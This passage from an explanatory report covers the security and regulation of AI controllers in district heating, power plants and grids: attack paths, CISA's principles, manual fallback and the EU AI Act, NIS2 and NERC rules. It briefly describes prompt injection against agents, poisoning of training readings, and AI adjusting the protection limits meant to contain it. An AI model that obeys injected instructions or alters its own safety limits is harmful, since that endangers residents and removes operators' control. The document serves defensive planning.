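| Model updates | Install an altered model | Signed updates, one site at a time, with the old version ready |
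| Supplier's cloud link | Send setpoints from the supplier's account | Limits in the PLC and a switch that staff can open |
| Sensor feeds | Make a sound model act on false temperatures | Independent instruments |
| An agent's permissions | Hide instructions in text the agent reads | Tools that can only read, or a person's approval for each action |

False training data is hard to notice. If an intruder alters the readings for the coldest hour of each day, only about 4 per cent of the records are false. The model's average prediction error may barely change, even though it was trained on false readings for the hours when heating matters most. The protected records used for testing should therefore include severe weather.

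A digital signature lets a device check who issued an update, but only if the check is turned on. Some of the devices that the intruders ruined at Polish wind farms could check signatures, but CERT Polska found the function switched off on all of them. The check also had a flaw that its maker fixed in a later version, so it might not have stopped the intruders even if it had been on.

The model's data is worth stealing. Developers often want network diagrams, operating sequences and years of readings in one place, and Volt Typhoon collected much the same material. The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners warn that central collections of plant data can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack. They add that readings used for training may survive in the model after the owner has deleted the originals.

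### The December 2025 principles for AI in control systems

CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies set out four principles. They are advice and create no legal duty.

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers build it securely, and the skills staff need to question it.
2. Decide whether AI suits the task, and manage its data, suppliers and connections. Owners should first ask whether an established tool would do.
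3. Set up governance and testing, with named people responsible and trials on test equipment before the system touches the plant.
4. Build in oversight and a safe way to fail, including a plan for bypassing or replacing the AI.

The agencies prefer that the control network send data out to the AI, and that the AI have no standing connection back in. For example, a program that predicts generator failures can receive vibration readings through a one-way link and send its advice to the maintenance office. An intruder who takes over that program can't use the link to reach the generator.

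A data diode, which lets data leave the plant but not enter it, works well for forecasting and advice, but an AI controller that changes setpoints has to send values back. The AI can leave its proposed values on an intermediate computer, and the plant's PLC collects them every five minutes. The PLC opens the connection, accepts only the expected dozen numbers, and checks them against its limits. An intruder who controls the AI can then still choose poor setpoints within the limits but can't use the connection to explore the plant. A diode would block this exchange, so the owner has to choose between its stronger protection and direct AI control.

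The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in control systems because they are unreliable and, in particular, can invent plausible but false answers. The agencies define safety as preventing physical harm to people and property. So a language model may draft a maintenance schedule, but it shouldn't decide whether a line is dead before a crew starts repairing it. Benchmark results from June 2026 show that language models have improved since the agencies wrote this. But those benchmarks measure how often answers are right on small test problems, and a rare wrong answer about a live line could still kill someone.

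The agencies also list what to demand from a supplier. The owner should be able to switch off the AI features, and should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. The supplier should say where it hosts the model and report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its commands from an operator's. That distinction would have been useful in Poland, where the managers first blamed a contractor.

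### Disconnecting the AI and running by hand

If staff suspect the AI, they need to remove it without stopping the plant. The simplest arrangement is a switch near the PLC that makes the PLC ignore the AI's values and follow the old rules, starting from the present settings. The owner can judge the design by asking whether someone could pull out the AI's network cable on a cold afternoon without any customer noticing. Customers might notice if the plant also uses that cable for operators' logins or weather data.

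Cutting the whole plant off from outside networks is a bigger decision, and staff should settle before an attack when they would do it. In January 2026, government agencies issued eight principles for connecting control systems, one of which is to have an isolation plan, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. CISA's zero-trust guide says the plan should name who may disconnect systems and when they should do it. If an intruder has reached the safety devices, shutting down may be right, because the loss from a shutdown is mostly financial. If the intruder is only on a disconnected workstation, the plant can keep running.

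Running a plant by hand requires gauges on the machines, valves with handwheels, printed instructions and enough staff. Owners who install an AI controller tend to lose the staff first, because the projected savings may depend on cutting the night shift.

### A town that loses its heating controls at −10 °C

A hypothetical district-heating company has one CHP plant and two pump stations, and heats 10,000 flats. An AI controller sets the supply temperature. At six on a weekday evening, when it is −10 °C outside, every screen in the control room freezes, and nobody knows whether a fault or an intruder caused it.

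| Period | Crews at the plant and pump stations | Control-system staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Read the gauges, keep water moving, check the boiler protection | Disconnect the AI and all outside links, and leave affected devices switched on | Call in more staff, then phone the grid operator, emergency services and national computer-emergency team |
| First day | Run each site by hand and report readings by radio every 15 minutes | Save the logs, then reload controllers from offline copies, one at a time | Check on frail residents, open heated halls and order mobile boilers |
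| First week | Return sites to automatic control one by one, with somebody present | Change all passwords, search for the way in and restore links singly | Borrow crews from neighbouring companies and decide when the AI may return |

Crews should first check whether heat is still flowing, because machinery can keep running when operators can no longer monitor it. The Polish wind farms, for example, kept generating after the intruders had wrecked the units that connected them to the distribution company. If the pumps are turning and the water leaves the plant at the right temperature, the crews should leave the settings alone and watch the gauges. They can look up the right temperature in a printed table. By the weather rule given earlier, it would be at least 85 °C.

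If the heat has stopped, flats with a 50-hour time constant fall below 18 °C at about half past nine. The managers should therefore set a deadline of, say, eight o'clock. If the boilers aren't running by then, the emergency services start moving the frailest residents, because waiting for a diagnosis would use up the time left before the night.

Before running a boiler by hand, the crew has to check that its cut-outs and relief valves still work. If an intruder may have changed the cut-outs' settings, the crew must choose between running a boiler that may be unsafe and leaving the town without heat. Older boilers with purely mechanical protection are useful in this situation, so a company replacing its equipment might keep one.

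If the heating fails, residents will switch on electric heaters. If each of the 10,000 flats uses 2 kilowatts, the local grid has to supply another 20 MW, perhaps just as the CHP plant has stopped generating, so the grid operator needs a phone call within the first hour.

Running three sites with two people each, in three eight-hour shifts, takes 18 people a day. A company with 24 operators can manage for several days. One that has cut its staff to eight will need help from its neighbours by the first morning.

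Control-system staff are under pressure to reload everything at once. In Poland, the factory resets shortened the outage but erased the evidence. Staff can compromise by setting aside one affected controller for investigators, replacing it with the spare, and resetting the others. The outside links have to stay cut until staff have found how the intruder got in.

The AI should be the last system restored after an intrusion. In Lviv the intruders had probably been in the network for about nine months before they acted. After a similar intrusion, a model that retrains every day would have learned from nine months of data that the intruders could have altered. The owner can go back to an older version, but it may not account for equipment added since. In midwinter it is probably wiser to run the plant on the old rules until spring.

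### Restarting a dead grid

If the electricity grid has collapsed, even an undamaged power station may be unable to start, because its pumps, fans and controls need electricity. A large steam plant can need tens of megawatts. Operators begin with power from a neighbouring grid or a self-starting station, often a hydroelectric plant. They use this power to energise a path to the next station, and connect some customers along the way to keep the voltage and frequency steady.

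Operators have to reconnect customers in small blocks. Suppose the first island has 1 GW·s of energy stored in its rotors and operators reconnect a district that used 20 MW before the blackout. By the formula used earlier, the frequency starts to fall at 0.5 Hz per second. After a winter day without power, every thermostat in the district turns on the heating at the same time, and demand may be 40 MW. The frequency then falls twice as fast, and the island may collapse again.

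AI controllers should not be used at this stage. A model trained on normal days has no examples of a restarting grid, and a program that switches thousands of heat pumps or batteries can destabilize an island of this size. The owner can set the devices to reconnect at random times after the grid operator announces that the grid is stable.

Relays and breakers in substations run on batteries that usually last for hours, not days. Once the batteries run out, crews can't safely reconnect a substation until they bring in a generator.

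Restoration takes much longer if large transformers are damaged, because manufacturers build them to order and delivery often takes two years or more. Suppose a company has 40 similar transformers, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, and a replacement takes two years. The company can expect 0.8 failures in that time, and there is about a 19 per cent chance that one spare won't be enough. A second spare reduces that chance to about 5 per cent. The calculation assumes independent failures, whereas an attacker might destroy five transformers in one night. Companies can prepare for that by sharing spares, provided their transformers have compatible voltages and dimensions and somebody has planned how to move a load of 100 tonnes or more. Relays that an intruder can't disable are cheaper, since they prevent much of the damage that makes spares necessary.

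### Practising

CISA advises reviewing response plans at least every three months and testing them at least once a year. Mischa Beckett of the contractor GDIT told MeriTalk's audience that hour-long tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack, are "very low cost and tremendously valuable as a first step". They show whether the phone numbers are current and whether two managers each think the other has the authority to order a shutdown.

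Crews have to run part of the plant by hand for a few hours to find problems that a discussion can't reveal, such as a handwheel that has rusted solid. A heating company can do this in April, when a mistake would be harmless. Grid companies also need joint exercises, since no single company can restart a country's grid. NERC has run one called GridEx across North America every two years since 2011. An exercise for an owner with an AI controller should include a scenario in which the model gives plausible but wrong setpoints while all its status lights are green.

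### A simulation of insiders

Most of these defences treat the attacker as an outsider. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Insider Threats Reshape Cybersecurity Risks in Power Grids* describes a simulation, reported in November 2026, that compared outsiders with people who have legitimate access. The researchers, at Michigan Technological University and the University of Michigan-Dearborn, modelled an attack on a power transmission system as a series of states. They estimated how often the system ends up in each state over the long run and weighted the states by their consequences.

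Insiders can reach the serious states in fewer steps, each more likely to succeed. If, for illustration, every step has a 50 per cent chance of success, an outsider who needs five steps succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, and an insider who needs two succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Monitoring that counts suspicious steps may rate the insider as the smaller danger because the insider takes fewer of them.

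Zero-trust separation of networks improved the combined risk score most, by 7.6 per cent. It cut one component of the score, modelled exposure to computer intrusion, by 68.55 per cent. Special workstations for administrators cut another, modelled exposure of physical equipment to computer attacks, by 45.58 per cent. The combined score changed much less than either component because no single measure substantially reduced all the main risks. The best measure also depended on the assumed mix of outsiders, insiders and compromised suppliers.

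These percentages come from a model rather than measurements on a grid. They would change with different assumed probabilities, so their decimal places don't indicate real precision. The broader finding is more useful because it agrees with the Polish record, where separation, passwords, blocking software and backups each mattered at a different point. For an AI controller, insiders include anyone who can change its training data or limits, and two people should have to approve such changes.

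### Utilities with one computer specialist

Small utilities object that they can't afford these measures. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media that a typical target has no control-system security team, just "one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs". Gary Barlet of Illumio said it isn't fair to expect a small water district to defend itself against automated attacks. Both work for companies that sell security products, but the cases in Littleton and Poland support their claims.

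Having one person monitor the system around the clock takes about five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. A utility with 30 staff won't hire five people for this, but if 20 utilities share the team, each pays for a quarter of a full-time post. Watters proposes this kind of solution, with direct funding, shared detection tools and regional coordination. CISA already offers Malcolm, a free program for analysing network traffic, although somebody still has to install it and read the results.

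If a shared monitoring centre can send commands to 20 control networks, an intruder who takes it over can reach all of them. The centre should instead receive copies of each network's traffic through one-way links, and its staff should phone the local operator when something looks wrong.

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security suggests that local specialists volunteer, partly through InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private citizens. Volunteers cost little and can help a utility list its devices or run an exercise. They are less useful in an emergency at night, and each one with a login adds to the insider risk, so they are better suited to giving advice than to administering systems.

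A small plant is easier to run by hand than a large one, and one technician may know every pump. Even with little money, that technician can take the controllers off the internet, change the factory passwords, store copies of the programs in a cupboard and print the phone list. An AI controller that needs a permanent cloud connection would give the same person a supplier, a model and a data feed to look after as well, and I think a small utility should wait until it has the staff for that.

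## Which rules apply, and who is answerable

The law seldom stops a small utility from using an AI controller before it has the staff to look after it. In the EU, North America and Britain, the strictest duties depend on the size of the company, the voltage of its lines or the stated purpose of its software, so they may not apply to a controller that could leave a town without heat.

### When the EU AI Act applies

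The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems. These include AI meant as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's preamble, describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people's health or property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function.

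The European Commission published draft guidelines on this category in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a system is high-risk only if it meets three conditions:

- its maker intends it as a safety component;
- it helps to run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure;
- the company using it is a "critical entity", meaning that a government has designated it as essential under a separate EU directive.

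The Act's high-risk category excludes software that only improves efficiency or cost. A controller like the one in the Trane trials, which chose setpoints to save electricity, would therefore probably not be high-risk. Cooling is not on the Act's list anyway, except perhaps as part of critical digital infrastructure such as a data centre.

A learned safety shield, however, would probably be high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent damage. The AI that protects a plant may therefore come with heavier legal duties than the AI that runs it. A shield built from rules that engineers write is generally not AI under the Act, so owners have a legal as well as a technical reason to prefer it.

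The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its help service for the Act.

| What the AI does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds information |
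| Warns the control room of a coming outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, where an error could affect stability | No | It has no direct link to the harm |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | It can detect problems but not act on them |

The first two systems could be the same product with different instructions for use. The Commission argues that a wrong outage warning doesn't cause an outage. This is true of false alarms, but in Ohio in 2003 the harm came from alarms that never appeared.

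The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The main requirements are these:

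- **Risk management:** the provider has to identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and test it against measures defined beforehand.
- **Logs:** the system has to record events automatically, and the provider and deployer have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- **Human oversight:** the people in charge have to be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. They also have to know that people tend to trust such systems too much.
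- **Robustness:** the system has to cope with errors and faults, for example through a backup, and resist false training data and manipulated inputs.

Six months of logs would probably not have reached back to the intruders' arrival in Lviv, about nine months before the heating failed.

The provider also checks its own work, because the Act doesn't require an outside body to inspect AI for energy supply. A major change needs a new check, but if a system goes on learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first check don't count as major. A controller could therefore retrain every day without a new check. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to a guide for energy companies on the legal site Mondaq.

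These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

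Systems in use before December 2027 come under these duties only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that regulators are to judge this by type and model. Retraining the same network on new data probably isn't a significant design change, though no court has decided the point. A private heating company that installs a controller in November 2027 could then run it for many years without coming under the new duties.

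### The EU's cybersecurity duties

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, applies whether or not a company uses AI. It covers electricity, gas, and district heating and cooling, usually for companies with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. These companies must manage the risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and their directors must approve and oversee the measures.

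Each country has to write the directive into national law. The French National Assembly passed a bill to do this at first reading on 17 November 2026, about two years late, and the bill still has to go through a joint committee with the Senate. Under its terms, as given in ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026), a company has to send a first alert within 24 hours of an important incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The most important companies can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover.

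The electricity network code on cybersecurity, a Commission regulation from 2024, adds duties for companies whose failure could disturb the flow of electricity between countries. Authorities rank companies by the size of that possible effect, and those with the largest must meet the strictest controls. The code does not cover plants that supply only heat, and a small generator would usually have too little effect to be covered.

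### North America's mandatory standards

NERC's standards are binding in the United States. NERC reported more than 1,800 registered companies and over 100 standards in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which it sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024. The law behind the standards excludes local electricity distribution.

The Critical Infrastructure Protection standards deal with security, and they sort control systems by the harm that their failure or misuse could do to the high-voltage grid. These are some of the thresholds:

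| Equipment | Category |
|---|---|
| Control centres of the largest grid operators | High |
| Control systems that affect 1,500 MW or more at one power station | Medium |
| Emergency load shedding of 300 MW or more under common control | Medium |
| Smaller power stations and substations on the high-voltage grid | Low, with far fewer duties |
| Local distribution lines, district heating, buildings and homes | Outside the standards |

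An AI controller can move a plant into a higher category. Suppose a power station has four 500 MW units with separate control systems. No single system affects 1,500 MW, so all four can be in the low category. A single AI controller that sets the output of all four units would affect 2,000 MW.

A system counts only if its failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A controller that commands batteries meets this test, but a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand usually doesn't, even if operators plan the whole day around it.

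The standards weren't written for models that change often. The version of the change-management standard that took effect in 2022 requires owners of systems rated medium or high to record the software installed on them, and to authorise and document each change. Owners of high-rated systems also have to test changes before using them. If a new set of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) counts as software, a controller that retrains every day needs 365 approvals a year, but the standard may require none if the weights count as data. An owner should get a written answer from the regulator on this question before choosing how often to retrain.

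### The British bill

Britain has no general AI law. Its cybersecurity regulations for essential services date from 2018 and mostly cover generators of 2 GW or more. That threshold is about 200 times the size guessed earlier for the plant that attackers stopped in July 2026.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to data centres, companies that manage other companies' IT, designated critical suppliers and large load controllers, according to *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* by the law firm Kennedys. Load controllers are companies that can remotely change how much electricity appliances use, and the proposed threshold for large ones is 300 MW.

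The bill was not yet law in mid-November 2026. The House of Commons had passed it after rejecting, by 255 votes to 77, a clause that would have required a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The House of Lords defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The next major vote was due on 24 November.

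Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the UK government proposed an amendment to help it learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) adds that the government is also looking at reports of near misses. Such reports would be useful for cases like the Polish turbine stoppage. The new duties are expected to take effect only around 2028, according to the compliance site compliancehub.wiki (2026).

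### An AI that sets the temperature in thousands of homes

Suppose a heating company in an EU town owns heat pumps in 10,000 homes, each drawing up to 3 kW. It buys a service from a software supplier abroad, whose AI controller runs in the cloud and sends every home a target temperature. The supplier aims to keep people comfortable and cut their bills.

Under the AI Act, the supplier is the provider, even though it is outside the EU, and the heating company is the deployer. Most people would call the heating company the operator, but the Act uses "operator" for both providers and deployers, so a contract should avoid the word. If the heating company sells a high-risk system under its own brand, it takes over the provider's duties. It may also take them over if it gives the AI a new safety task, such as preventing frozen pipes in place of the old frost protection. If residents buy the service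 themselves, there may be no deployer, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to ship them without known exploitable flaws and to provide security updates. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injury or damage caused by defective products, including software.

| Law | Supplier | Heating company | Why it may not help |
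|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, testing, documentation | Oversight, logs, incident reports | The AI's purpose is comfort and savings |
| NIS2 | Possibly, as a cloud provider | Security, including the supplier's, and incident reports | The company may be too small |
| Electricity network code | Unlikely | Unlikely | 30 MW hardly affects other countries |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secure devices and updates, if it makes them | None, unless it sells them as its own | The main duties start in December 2027 |
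| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury or damage | The same, if it sells under its own name | It covers only products sold after 9 December 2026 |

Suppose the model, with no intruder involved, handles a cold spell badly and sets every home to 14 °C on a night when it is −10 °C outside. If the disruption is severe enough, the heating company has to report it under NIS2, and an injured resident may be able to claim against the supplier. But none of these laws clearly required anyone to test the model in cold weather before connecting it, because they cover security before an incident and compensation after it, not the quality of the controller's decisions.

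The supplier could object that heating for comfort isn't a safety function. The Commission's guidelines take much the same view of AI built into products. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they exclude parts meant for comfort, convenience or optimisation, whose failure is unlikely to endanger anyone. That exclusion is reasonable for a healthy adult in a well-insulated flat, but not for a frail person in the leaky house described earlier. The Act's amended definition of a safety component, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also covers a part whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A court could read that wording more broadly than the Commission does.

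In the United States, NERC's standards would not cover these homes because they are on local distribution lines, and any rules would come mainly from the states. In Britain, the supplier would need about 100,000 heat pumps of 3 kW to reach the bill's 300 MW threshold. Gas boilers would add almost nothing to that total.

The heating company can close part of the gap by contract. McCann FitzGerald notes that a critical entity can use its purchasing documents to demand that a supplier comply with the high-risk rules, without having to tell the supplier of its status. A company that isn't a critical entity could make the same demand. The heating company should also require the supplier to give notice of new model versions and keep logs for several years, and it should set each thermostat to a minimum temperature that the cloud can't lower.

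### Stricter rules or faster approval

The argument for stricter rules is mainly about scope. A size threshold exempts small plants, although one supplier or one password can connect many of them. Dan Bird of the security company Horizon3.ai told Zorz that the next attack "could hit multiple smaller operators at once". In its November report, the House of Lords' National Resilience Committee also called the scope of the British bill limited and urged ministers to widen it. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes a proposal by Lord Birt for a single regulator that could recommend adding new sectors, which the government has so far rejected.

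Classifying AI by its purpose has a similar weakness, because the supplier writes the statement of purpose. Regulators could instead classify each system by what its worst command would do, using the inventory of megawatts and homes described earlier. Severe-weather tests would then be required for an optimiser that can shut off heat to 10,000 homes, but not for a robot that takes pictures.

Operators reply that slow approval also causes problems. NERC argues in its comments that the grid is becoming more complex while skilled workers are scarce, and that AI could let less experienced staff do the work of senior operators. If an AI controller saves 9 per cent, as at one of the Trane sites, a cooling plant that uses 10 gigawatt-hours a year wastes 900 megawatt-hours for each year of delay. Approval can also delay repairs, since a model with a known fault stays in use until its replacement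 is approved.

NERC's list of possible uses is weak evidence of these benefits because it draws partly on a 2016 slide presentation and AI-generated text, as a footnote acknowledges. One of NERC's suggestions is to let AI adapt protection settings so that people don't have to change them, which would give the AI access to the limits that are supposed to contain it.

The complaint about slow approval is also less convincing in the EU, where the duties that companies call burdensome mostly don't apply to optimisers and so can hardly be keeping them out. It is stronger for medium- and high-impact systems in North America, where each new version of a model might need its own paperwork.

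A regulator could speed up approval of new versions of a controller by approving its limits and a fixed set of tests once, then letting each version go live if it passes. The EU's rule on planned changes already allows something like this for high-risk systems. The tests would have to include cold spells and false sensor readings, and the regulator would have to keep some tests hidden from the developers.
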